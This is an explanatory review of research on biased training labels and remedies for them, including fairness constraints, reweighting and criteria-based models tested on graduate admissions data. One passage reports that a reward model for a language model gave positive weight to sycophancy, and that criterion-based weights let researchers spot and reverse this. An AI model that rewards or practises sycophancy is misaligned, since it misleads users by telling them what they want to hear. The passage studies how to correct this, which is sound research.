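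Mhasawade and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detecting biased labels. Their method needs at least one other, unbiased measure of the target, or enough knowledge of the field to say how the label came about. They treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, but that number, like the diabetes label in Nastl and Hardt's tests, depends on seeing a doctor. Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. If having fewer visits led doctors to miss illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one.

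Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the target directly where possible, even if only for a small group. A firm could give paid trial work to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants, including some its managers would have rejected, and see whether those with career gaps do worse. That might be too few to train a model, but enough to check one feature. If an organisation can't measure the target at all, it can simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions, as the researchers did with the felony cases. If the smaller model performs better across the whole range, the choice of model doesn't depend on the exact assumption. If the better model changes within the range, somebody has to justify relying on one part of it.

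They also advise particular caution about features with no obvious connection to the risk, because these rarely improve predictions of the target much and may make them worse.

The theorem compares leaving a feature out with using it as the biased label suggests, but an analyst who knows more might find a better use for it. Suppose the city with two districts could supervise only 150 people. Of the 150 selected, 96 would be frequent offenders if the model used the district, and about 102 if it did not. An analyst who knew the arrest rates in each district could choose the 150 people arrested in the lightly policed district, 120 of whom are frequent offenders. This resembles Mayson's proposal to let arrests count differently depending on race. But it requires a good estimate of how much more often the police make arrests in one district than the other. To justify leaving the district out,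 the analyst only needs to know that, among people with the same record, its link with offending is weak or negative.

More recent experiments support the general point about removing features. Ceccon and colleagues added label bias to their datasets and removed features one at a time, so that the remaining ones revealed less about group membership. The same amount of label bias then caused less unfairness. In two datasets whose features already revealed little about the group, including COMPAS, even the most extreme label bias made no significant difference. These experiments measured the gap between groups, not accuracy in predicting the target, so they don't test the theorem directly.

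Isley and colleagues tested this effect using admissions scores that they had biased themselves. A model given every available input predicted the biased scores more accurately than one restricted to criteria the admissions staff considered relevant, but it predicted the original scores less accurately. They call the theorem an important insight but note that it provides no constructive method for deciding which features to remove.

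## Whether fairness constraints can undo biased labels

Removing features is one way to keep old bias out of a model. Another is to keep them and add a fairness constraint, which requires the model to treat groups alike in some measurable way, such as by selecting the same share of each. Constraints usually make a model look less accurate. Jones and colleagues found this with the four-fifths rule, but they measured accuracy against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, the constrained model may not actually be less accurate.

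Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group is competent. Its managers hired all 500 competent As but only 200 of the 500 competent Bs. A rule that selects every competent applicant differs from the managers' decisions on 300 Bs, so it is 85 per cent accurate against the hiring records. A rule that selects the competent As and no Bs differs on 200, so it is 90 per cent accurate. Measured against actual competence, the first rule is 100 per cent accurate and the second 75 per cent. A constraint that forced the firm to change from the second rule to the first would seem to lower accuracy by 5 points but would actually raise it by 25.

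### The argument that the trade-off is an illusion

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, complain that researchers cite label bias as a reason to build fair models, then forget about it when testing those models. They assume that a protected attribute has no bearing on the true label. They argue that if a model then gives two groups different rates of favourable predictions, "at least one of these distributions must be wrong", and correcting it could improve accuracy.

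Fairness constraints may undo biased labels, but they aren't guaranteed to, because a model that picks people at random also treats groups alike. Wick and colleagues created artificial versions of the COMPAS data in which the true labels were independent of the protected attribute, then generated biased labels from the true ones. They trained a series of models that differed only in how strongly they enforced fairness. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the true ones.

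Wick and colleagues also proposed a way to enforce fairness without relying on labels. They add this penalty to the training error:

(average predicted probability in one group − average predicted probability in the other)²

The program computes the fairness penalty on people whose outcomes nobody has recorded, so biased labels can't distort the penalty. In simulations, this method improved both fairness and accuracy.

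NeurIPS accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). According to the meta-review, reviewers found the paper's ideas more interesting than most but its experiments lacking. One reviewer objected that all the data were synthetic and that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that when labels are biased, the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is between fairness and past unfairness. If lenders marked creditworthy black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that contradicts those labels is correct, but its accuracy score falls. Cooper and Abrams add that talk of the "cost of fairness" puts the burden of proof on fairness alone, when people could equally speak of the cost of accuracy.

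### Constraints that recover the best rule

These arguments don't show whether a constraint leads to the right model or just a different one. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that under certain conditions it leads to exactly the right model, meaning the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about the true labels. They assume that such a rule exists for each group and may differ between groups.

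In an example of their model with 800 As and 200 Bs, half of each group have promising files. Of those, 80 per cent are qualified, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The best rule therefore selects everyone with a promising file. But the records wrongly label a random 40 per cent of the qualified Bs as unqualified. Among Bs with promising files, only 48 per cent are now labelled qualified, so a model trained to match the records will reject them all.

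| | Select promising As and Bs | Select promising As only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes according to the records | 224 | 220 |
| Real mistakes | 200 | 260 |
| Share of qualified As selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified Bs selected | 80% | 0% |

An equal opportunity constraint fixes this by requiring a model to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. An analyst can check only the people recorded as qualified, but because the errors in the records are random, the 60 Bs recorded as qualified are a representative sample of the 100 who really are. The best rule selects 80 per cent of the 60, as it does of the 100, so it passes the test. A model that rejects every B can pass only by rejecting every A as well, which would raise its recorded mistakes to 460. Of the models that satisfy the constraint, the best rule has the fewest recorded mistakes.

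Blum and Stangl also consider records that are missing altogether. Let r be group B's share of the population, and η the probability that a person's true label differs from what the best rule predicts. Qualified Bs stay in the data with probability β₊ and unqualified Bs with probability β₋, and the records then describe a share ν of the remaining qualified Bs as unqualified. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

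(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The constrained model rejects everyone if the first condition fails and accepts everyone if the second fails. Both conditions are easier to meet when group B is small, because the accurate data on group A then outweigh the biased data on group B. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

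Closely related constraints do not work as well. Equalised odds also requires a model to select the same share of the *unqualified* people in each group. This rules out the best rule in the example, which selects 20 per cent of the As recorded as unqualified but 37 per cent of the Bs recorded as unqualified, because many of those Bs are really qualified.

Demographic parity has trouble with missing records. If half of each group is qualified but half of the qualified Bs are missing from the data, a perfect rule selects 50 per cent of the As on file but only a third of the Bs. Parity requires equal rates, so it would force the rule to make mistakes. Blum and Stangl call parity inadequate for wrong labels too, but that seems too harsh. Wrong labels don't change how many Bs are on file, so the best rule still selects half of each group, which satisfies parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in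 *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later worked out exactly when parity recovers the best rule, and the example with 800 As and 200 Bs meets their conditions.

Sharma and Deshpande also prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that they remain sufficient if some people are harder to classify than others, up to a limit. The result extends to any population if the model the analyst wants to recover can leave uncertain cases unclassified. The constrained model then matches that model on every case that model classifies.

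Their results are less encouraging when bias recurs. Suppose the data pass through several rounds of bias, each of which may also lose up to 10 per cent of the records of unqualified Bs. With the η of 0.2 and the 20 per cent share of Bs in the example, Sharma and Deshpande's bound allows a guarantee of recovery for at most 14 rounds. If the same process keeps losing such records indefinitely, recovery becomes impossible.

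All these theorems assume that the best rule already satisfies the constraint, and Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming that the groups are equally qualified. The bias must also affect qualified Bs at random. It did not in an earlier example, where managers hired a fifth of the competent Bs who had attended historically black colleges and three-fifths of the other competent Bs. If there are equally many Bs of each kind, graduates of those colleges make up 60 per cent of the competent Bs but only a third of those hired. Judged by the managers' decisions, a model that rejected all of these graduates and selected every other competent B would appear to select 67 per cent of the competent Bs, when it would actually select 40 per cent.

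### Giving past cases different weights

An analyst can also correct the training data and then train without a constraint. In the example, the records show 60 qualified and 140 unqualified Bs, while the As are evenly split. If each B recorded as qualified counts as 2⅓ people, the Bs are evenly split too. Among Bs with promising files, those recorded as qualified now have a total weight of 112 and those recorded as unqualified have 52, so the model selects Bs with promising files.

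Blum and Stangl show that this method works for missing records and for wrong labels but can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of Bs are qualified, the records wrongly list half of those as unqualified, and two-thirds of the truly unqualified Bs are missing. The records then list a quarter of the remaining Bs as qualified, which is the correct share, so the method changes nothing. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in such cases if the two conditions hold.

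| | Qualified Bs missing | Qualified Bs recorded as unqualified | Both, and unqualified Bs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from a different account of how bias arises. They imagine a decision-maker who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. Formally, the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of bias, and the true labels satisfy the fairness constraint. "Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The true probability of label y for a person with features x is then proportional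 to

(biased probability of y) × exp( Σ λₖ cₖ(x, y) )

where each cₖ expresses one fairness constraint and λₖ says how strongly the decision-maker violated it. For demographic parity, this means that bias divides the odds of a favourable label by the same number for everyone in the disadvantaged group, and multiplies the odds for everyone else.

Suppose bias divides Bs' odds of a favourable label by four. A B whose true chance is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, gets a favourable label 50 per cent of the time. A B whose true chance is 20 per cent gets one about 6 per cent of the time. Counting favourable labels for Bs four times as heavily as unfavourable ones restores the true odds for both. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on data weighted this way is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people.

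To find the weights, Jiang and Nachum's program trains a model and checks whether it selects the disadvantaged group less often than average. If so, the program raises the weight of that group's favourable labels and trains again. It never changes a label or a feature, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

The weights are right only if the bias took the assumed form. If managers instead reject half of the competent Bs, an 80 per cent chance of acceptance falls to 40 and a 20 per cent chance falls to 10. That divides the odds by 6 in the first case and by 2.25 in the second, so no single weight can correct both. The procedure also stops once the model satisfies the fairness constraint. Nobody has recorded the true labels, so the model can't be checked against them, and the size of the correction comes from the assumption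 that they are fair.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues also show how the damage varies with the share of wrong labels. They changed 0, 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in their datasets. The table gives the equal opportunity gap on unaltered labels, in percentage points. This gap is the share of deserving people the model recognises in the advantaged group minus the share in the disadvantaged group. The last column shows how well the features predict group membership, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

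| Data and group | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Census income, marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Community crime rates, race | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
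| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |

Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. On the COMPAS, employment and credit data, the models also correctly identified fewer deserving people in the advantaged group. When features reveal little about group membership, a model can't limit the effect of the wrong labels to one group, so its decisions become harsher for everyone.

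When 20 per cent of the labels were changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows how biased labels can mislead someone monitoring fairness. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour. Parikh and colleagues used photographs of faces and shrank the correct outlines for some of the women but none of the men. They scored models by overlap, which is the area the predicted and labelled outlines share divided by the total area they cover together.

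When the share of women with wrong outlines rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the biased labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the correct outlines. The model had probably learned to draw women's faces too small, so its outlines better matched test labels with the same error. A developer who saw only the biased labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

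Parikh and colleagues then added fairness penalties calculated from the model's predictions and the available labels. With half of the women's outlines wrong, the true gap was 5.5 points without a penalty and between 5.6 and 5.8 with one. Penalties did better on skin lesions, where they cut a gap of 19.6 points to between 13.1 and 13.9, but overall accuracy fell slightly. These results don't contradict Blum and Stangl's theorem, because the wrongly labelled pixels all lay at the edges of faces, so the pixels still labelled as face were not a random sample of the true ones.

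The researchers' own method learns a separate outlining style for each group and then applies the men's style to everyone, which reduced the gap on faces to 0.5 points. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels. When all the women's outlines were wrong, the gap was still about 9 points.

### When the groups really differ

Defenders of accuracy reply that this argument depends on a disputed assumption, that the groups do not differ on the target itself. If they do differ, a constraint that treats them as equal adds mistakes. Wick and colleagues accept this and say their conclusions should be rejected wherever their assumptions don't apply.

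The managers in the career-gap example hired 50 per cent of As and 25 per cent of Bs. Suppose the firm can rank applicants perfectly within each group and only has to decide how many to select. The table shows the share of all 2,000 applicants the firm would judge correctly.

| | 50% of Bs are competent | 25% of Bs are competent |
|---|---|---|
| Select 50% of As and 25% of Bs | 87.5% | 100% |
| Select 50% of each group | 100% | 87.5% |

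The hiring records are the same in both columns, and choosing the wrong policy is equally bad in either. Prejudice and a real difference in competence may also each explain part of the gap in hiring. Parity makes fewer mistakes if more than 37.5 per cent of Bs are competent, so the firm needs only a rough estimate of that share to choose between the two policies.

Equal opportunity can add mistakes too, even though it allows different selection rates. The firm in an earlier example that hires everyone with a strong CV finds 28 of the 34 top performers in group A, or 82 per cent, but only 7 of the 16 in group B, or 44 per cent. It makes 30 mistakes, including wrong hires and missed top performers. Equal opportunity requires the two percentages to match. Turning away nearly half of the group A applicants with strong CVs achieves this with the fewest mistakes, but it raises the total to about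 37 and helps no one in group B.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, avoid the problem by measuring accuracy against a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the target. They prove that fairness and accuracy agree in that world. They justify equal rates across groups in that world by presuming that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

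Hellman distinguishes injustice that distorts data from injustice that data accurately record. Predictions for the fictitious world are more accurate about real borrowers if biased records caused the difference, but less accurate if discrimination made people more likely to default. In the second case, a lender could still defend the predictions on Hellman's grounds, but not as more accurate.

Even with accurate labels, there isn't always a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared property tax assessments in the United States with the sale prices of 26 million homes. Assessors who know little about a home tend to value it too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones too little. In simulations, adding facts about the property usually made assessments more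 accurate, and when it did, the tax also became fairer more than 99 per cent of the time. But these gains came from better information, not from a fairness constraint. Smith and colleagues also define fairness as taxing homes in proportion to their value, which perfect accuracy would guarantee.

### Telling biased labels from real differences

Deciding whether to impose a constraint therefore requires evidence from outside the dataset. Comparing constrained and unconstrained models on the recorded labels can't help, because the unconstrained model will score higher whether the labels are biased or the groups really differ.

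Trial work could settle this question, just as it could show whether a single feature is useful. The firm could try out 100 randomly chosen Bs. It would expect about 50 to prove competent if its managers had been prejudiced, and about 25 if they had been right. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 10.

Where nobody can run such a trial, independent records may show whether the groups differ. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates. That supports a constraint on a model trained on those arrests, but it is little evidence about other crimes. Experiments can also test the people who produce the labels for bias. If employers respond less often to the same résumé when it carries a black-sounding name, they are biased whether or not the groups differ in qualifications. A large enough experiment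 also indicates how much bias to correct.

Parikh and colleagues tried to detect wrong labels without outside evidence, by counting the pixels where a model's confident predictions differed from its training labels. On the photographs of faces, this suspected error rate stayed at about 3 per cent for men. For women it rose from 3.1 per cent when none of their outlines were wrong to 9.3 per cent when a quarter were and 15 per cent when half were. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had no correct ones to learn from. An employer that had been prejudiced against every member of a group for as long as it kept records would face the same difficulty.

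## Choosing features by stated criteria instead of past importance

An employer that has always been prejudiced against a group has no reliable records to learn from, but it may still be able to say what the job requires. It could ask people who know the work which facts about an applicant matter, and give the model only those. The employer would then choose features without considering how well they predicted its past decisions. This helps only if people can establish which features are relevant without relying on the biased record.

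### Choosing features and weighting them

Training a model normally both selects the features and decides how much each one counts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued that experts are good at selecting features but bad at weighting them. In one study he describes, doctors recorded details of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the details they had recorded did predict survival.

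Dawes found something similar when he compared three ways of predicting how faculty in his psychology department at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, though he could check only 23 of the 111 students. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. The sum of those three measures, after they were put on a common scale, reached 0.48.

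Equal weights can do this well because moderate changes in the weights hardly alter the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Regression weights are also unstable in small samples, and Dawes advises having 15 to 20 cases per feature before trusting them.

Adding up three numbers requires no labels, so Dawes recommends the method when the target can't be measured, as when a department wants students who will flourish decades later. The experts only have to know which features matter and whether each counts for or against an applicant. Because the weights aren't fitted to the past record, prejudice in that record can't distort them, though it might have influenced what the experts believe. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, observes that such models have expertise "smuggled into the choice of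 variables". Prejudice could also enter through that choice.

### 396 criteria for admission

In their admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues let experts choose the features but fitted the weights to biased labels. They created the labels by raising men's real scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each. At the largest b, 2.5, a man's recorded score averaged five points higher than an equally good woman's.

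Isley and colleagues gave their models two kinds of input. The first was text embeddings, the numerical summaries of the files mentioned earlier. They used about 1,000 numbers for each applicant, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself.

The second was a set of 396 criteria, which the researchers developed with the admissions staff from the staff's scoring guide. Of these, 335 describe transcripts, including grades in particular courses. Another 39 concern letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. The criteria leave out demographic facts. A language model read each file and filled in the values, and the researchers call the result a rubric embedding.

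The researchers tested how much each input revealed about gender by training models to predict gender from it. They measured each model's AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

| Input | AUC for predicting gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full files | 99.6% |
| Embeddings of files with names, pronouns and other signs of gender removed | 81.3% |
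| The 396 criteria | 61.7% |

Editing the files therefore left a lot of information about gender in them. Choosing features by the stated criteria left much less, although nobody had picked the criteria to reduce it.

### How much bias a model inherits

The researchers measured a model's bias as its average prediction for male versions of the applications minus its average prediction for female versions. They used a language model to mark every name, pronoun, title and other clue to gender in the files, and a second model to check its work. They then swapped in names from past applicants from the same country and made other substitutions, such as replacing a sorority with a fraternity.

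Isley and colleagues prove that for a model trained on biased labels, this bias equals

bias when trained on true labels + (men's average bonus − women's average bonus) × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions)

As before, π is the probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. The proof starts from the average bonus for a file with a given π, which is b(2π − 1). Rewriting the file from female to male changes only π, so the prediction changes by 2b times the change in π, plus any change the true scores would have produced.

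For the full text embeddings, rewriting a file changed π by about 91 percentage points. The model trained on true scores rated male versions 0.64 points lower, so the formula gives

−0.64 + 2b × 0.91

This comes to about 1.2 points in favour of men when b is 1 and 3.9 points when b is 2.5. The fitted models matched these predictions almost perfectly. With a different, openly available embedding, rewriting changed π by only 67 points, and the models inherited correspondingly less bias. Yet that embedding's AUC for gender was 98.2 per cent, almost as high as the first one's. Inherited bias depends on how far the estimated probability moves, which AUC does not capture because it depends only on whether men rank above women.

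The formula assumes that, within each sex, the bonus is unrelated to anything else in the file. Real prejudice may be stronger against some women, such as mothers or graduates of women's colleges, than against others. A model could then learn to penalise those characteristics as well.

### Comparison with other remedies

The researchers next admitted each model's top-ranked 20 per cent of applicants. With ordinary text embeddings, the share of women fell to almost zero when the male advantage was largest. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model replaced strong women with weaker men. The table compares six kinds of model across the range of b.

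| What the model uses | Male version favoured over female? | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Yes, increasingly as b rises | Almost no women at b = 2.5 |
| Embeddings of redacted files | No, by construction | Fewer women and lower true scores than with criteria |
| Average of the predictions for both versions | No, by construction | Better than most alternatives, but substantially fewer women and a much weaker class than with criteria |
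| Embeddings with each number made uncorrelated with gender | Moderately | Lower true scores than with criteria |
| Embeddings and criteria together | Yes | Fewer women and lower true scores than with criteria alone |
| Criteria only | Virtually no difference | Most balanced, with the highest true scores |

Redaction passes the test of swapping names and pronouns because it deletes them, but the rest of the file can still carry the bias. If a redacted file looks 80 per cent likely to be a man's, it gains 1.2 points at b = 2.

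Averaging has an advantage over redaction because the model trains with names and pronouns included. It can therefore attribute most of the men's bonus to them instead of to subjects or hobbies that men happen to prefer. Averaging then cancels the effect of the names and pronouns, which is probably why averaging beat most of the other remedies.

But averaging also cancels differences that did no harm. The text model trained on true scores favoured female versions by 0.64 points, so averaging the two versions equally takes about 0.32 points from each woman and gives the same amount to each man. That would be right if the admissions officers had been biased against men, but Isley and colleagues found no sign of this. Among applicants who matched on the criteria, men and women had similar true scores, with no significant difference. The text model had apparently used gender as a stand-in for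 qualifications that the embeddings captured poorly. Averaging removed the stand-in without adding the missing information about qualifications, so women lost credit they deserved.

Making each number uncorrelated with gender pushes decisions towards demographic parity, whether or not men and women in the pool are equally qualified. Isley and colleagues think this explains the weaker class. They add that American courts might treat the method as illegal balancing by sex or race.

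The criteria-based model was competitive when the researchers judged the classes by applicants' earlier grades and standardised test scores, but some alternatives did better on some of these measures.

### Why a worse fit to the biased scores gave a better fit to the true ones

The criteria-based model could do worse than the text models on the biased scores but better on the true ones. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same values on all the criteria and an average true score of 14. With b = 2, the men's recorded scores average 16 and the women's 12. A model that uses only the criteria predicts 14 for everyone. A model that also uses the text embeddings can infer gender from them, and predicts 16 for the men and 12 for the women. Its average squared error is 4 lower than the criteria-only model's on the recorded scores and 4 higher on the true ones.

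Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' exclusion theorem describes this situation, in which an extra input helps to predict the label but not the target. The admissions officers based their scores almost entirely on things the criteria cover, so once a model has the criteria, the embeddings add little information about the true score. Most of what they add about the biased score is gender.

The argument fails if the criteria leave out something important that the embeddings capture. To test how much omissions matter, the researchers trained models on random selections of the inputs, from a tenth to the full set. The models showed almost no bias between male and female versions however many inputs they had, but models with more inputs admitted better classes. So a short list of criteria may be as neutral between the sexes on this test as a long one and still be bad at finding good students.

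### Bias in the weights

A relevant feature can still get the wrong weight. Suppose there are equal numbers of male and female applicants, and recorded scores are 2 points too low for women and 2 points too high for men. Past public service adds 2 points to an applicant's true score, and 60 per cent of women but only 40 per cent of men have done some. Because most people with public service are women, their recorded scores are on average 0.4 points too low, while everyone else's are 0.4 points too high. If public service is the model's only input, it gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 2. The model then undervalues everyone who has done public service, including men, but this affects more women than men.

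The researchers made this problem more severe by giving the bonus instead to applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's scores. The criteria-based model still treated male and female versions of a file alike, since changing a woman's name doesn't change her degree. It also admitted more women than the text model did. But the true quality of its class declined as the bonus grew, and eventually fell below that of the text model's class. College major was one of the criteria, so the model could learn the unjustified bonus directly.

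Equal weights would avoid this, but they suit a short list like Dawes's better than one with 396 items. Transcripts supply 335 of the criteria, so equal weights would give transcripts about 85 per cent of the total weight. The staff would first have to combine the criteria into a few broader scores, and choosing how to combine them is itself a way of weighting them.

A less drastic remedy is to let the data determine the size of each weight but not its direction. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Constitutions to Control*, a paper on training language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second program that uses judgements by people or other models to learn which answers are better. These judgements are labels, and they can be biased too. The researchers scored answers on criteria drawn from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes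 how its Claude models should behave, and then fitted a weight to each criterion.

One of the three models the researchers studied gave positive weight to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in its judgements, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the mistake and reverse it. They also fitted a version in which good behaviour could not have a negative weight, nor bad behaviour a positive one.

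Such a rule would not fix the public service example, because the weight of 1.2 is already positive. It would only partly help holders of the training certificate, because the certificate's weight would rise from negative to zero when it should be positive.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested gender bias. A language model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person. The researchers altered a growing share of the judgements to favour the stereotypical job. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models they trained, and those language models also began to recommend more stereotypical films. Reward models based on criteria passed on little of the bias. One criterion measured whether the language model treated similar people differently, but none recorded which sex benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to favour stereotypes.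 The researchers acknowledge that it could still have learned to do so if other criteria had correlated with stereotypical recommendations.

### Bias in the criteria

People can also be wrong about what is relevant. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Discrimination Meets Meritocracy* describes a study in which participants decided which attributes mattered for a job. They considered legally protected characteristics highly relevant to most jobs, and even those who understood discrimination law thought it fair to favour them. The Duke Power Company's diploma requirement was also a stated criterion, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

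Isley and colleagues built their criteria carefully, but one of their steps could be risky elsewhere. When an early model's predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements, the researchers asked what relevant information they had missed. This is sensible if the judgements are sound. At a firm with prejudiced managers, a manager asked the same question might cite a woman's career gap to explain her low rating, and the gap would then become a criterion. The firm would again be choosing features because they predicted its old decisions.

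A relevant criterion may also rest on someone else's biased opinion. Several of the criteria measure how strongly a recommender endorses the applicant. If recommenders praise men more warmly than equally good women, the model will favor men. Swapping names and pronouns wouldn't reveal this bias, because the praise stays the same.

Leaving out group membership reduces accuracy where membership is relevant to the target. Diabetes criteria that omitted race would again miss cases among Asian Americans. Isley and colleagues accept this limitation and note that their method could also prevent a school from deliberately favouring a disadvantaged group.

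The comparison favored the criteria. The researchers derived them from the same guide that the officers had used to produce the "true" scores, so the criteria were bound to predict those scores well. If the guide overvalued something, the criteria and the "true" scores would both overvalue it too.

In a further check, Isley and colleagues used a different target. They treated the first-year grades of students who had enrolled in 2024, in core quantitative courses, as the truth. They again raised the men's results and lowered the women's, this time by up to one grade point on average, and trained models on the altered grades. The criteria-based models selected students with higher real grades than the text models did, and the share of women changed much less as the bias grew. This is better evidence that the criteria are relevant, because the officers did not award the grades. But it covers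 only admitted students who chose to enroll, and quantitative grades are only part of what a public policy school wants.

The researchers also found a similar pattern when they repeated the main experiment with a bonus for white applicants from the United States. All these tests used applicants to one master's programme and bias that the researchers designed. They expect the method to work wherever experts can clearly say what they are looking for, including in hiring, but have not tested it on real hiring decisions.
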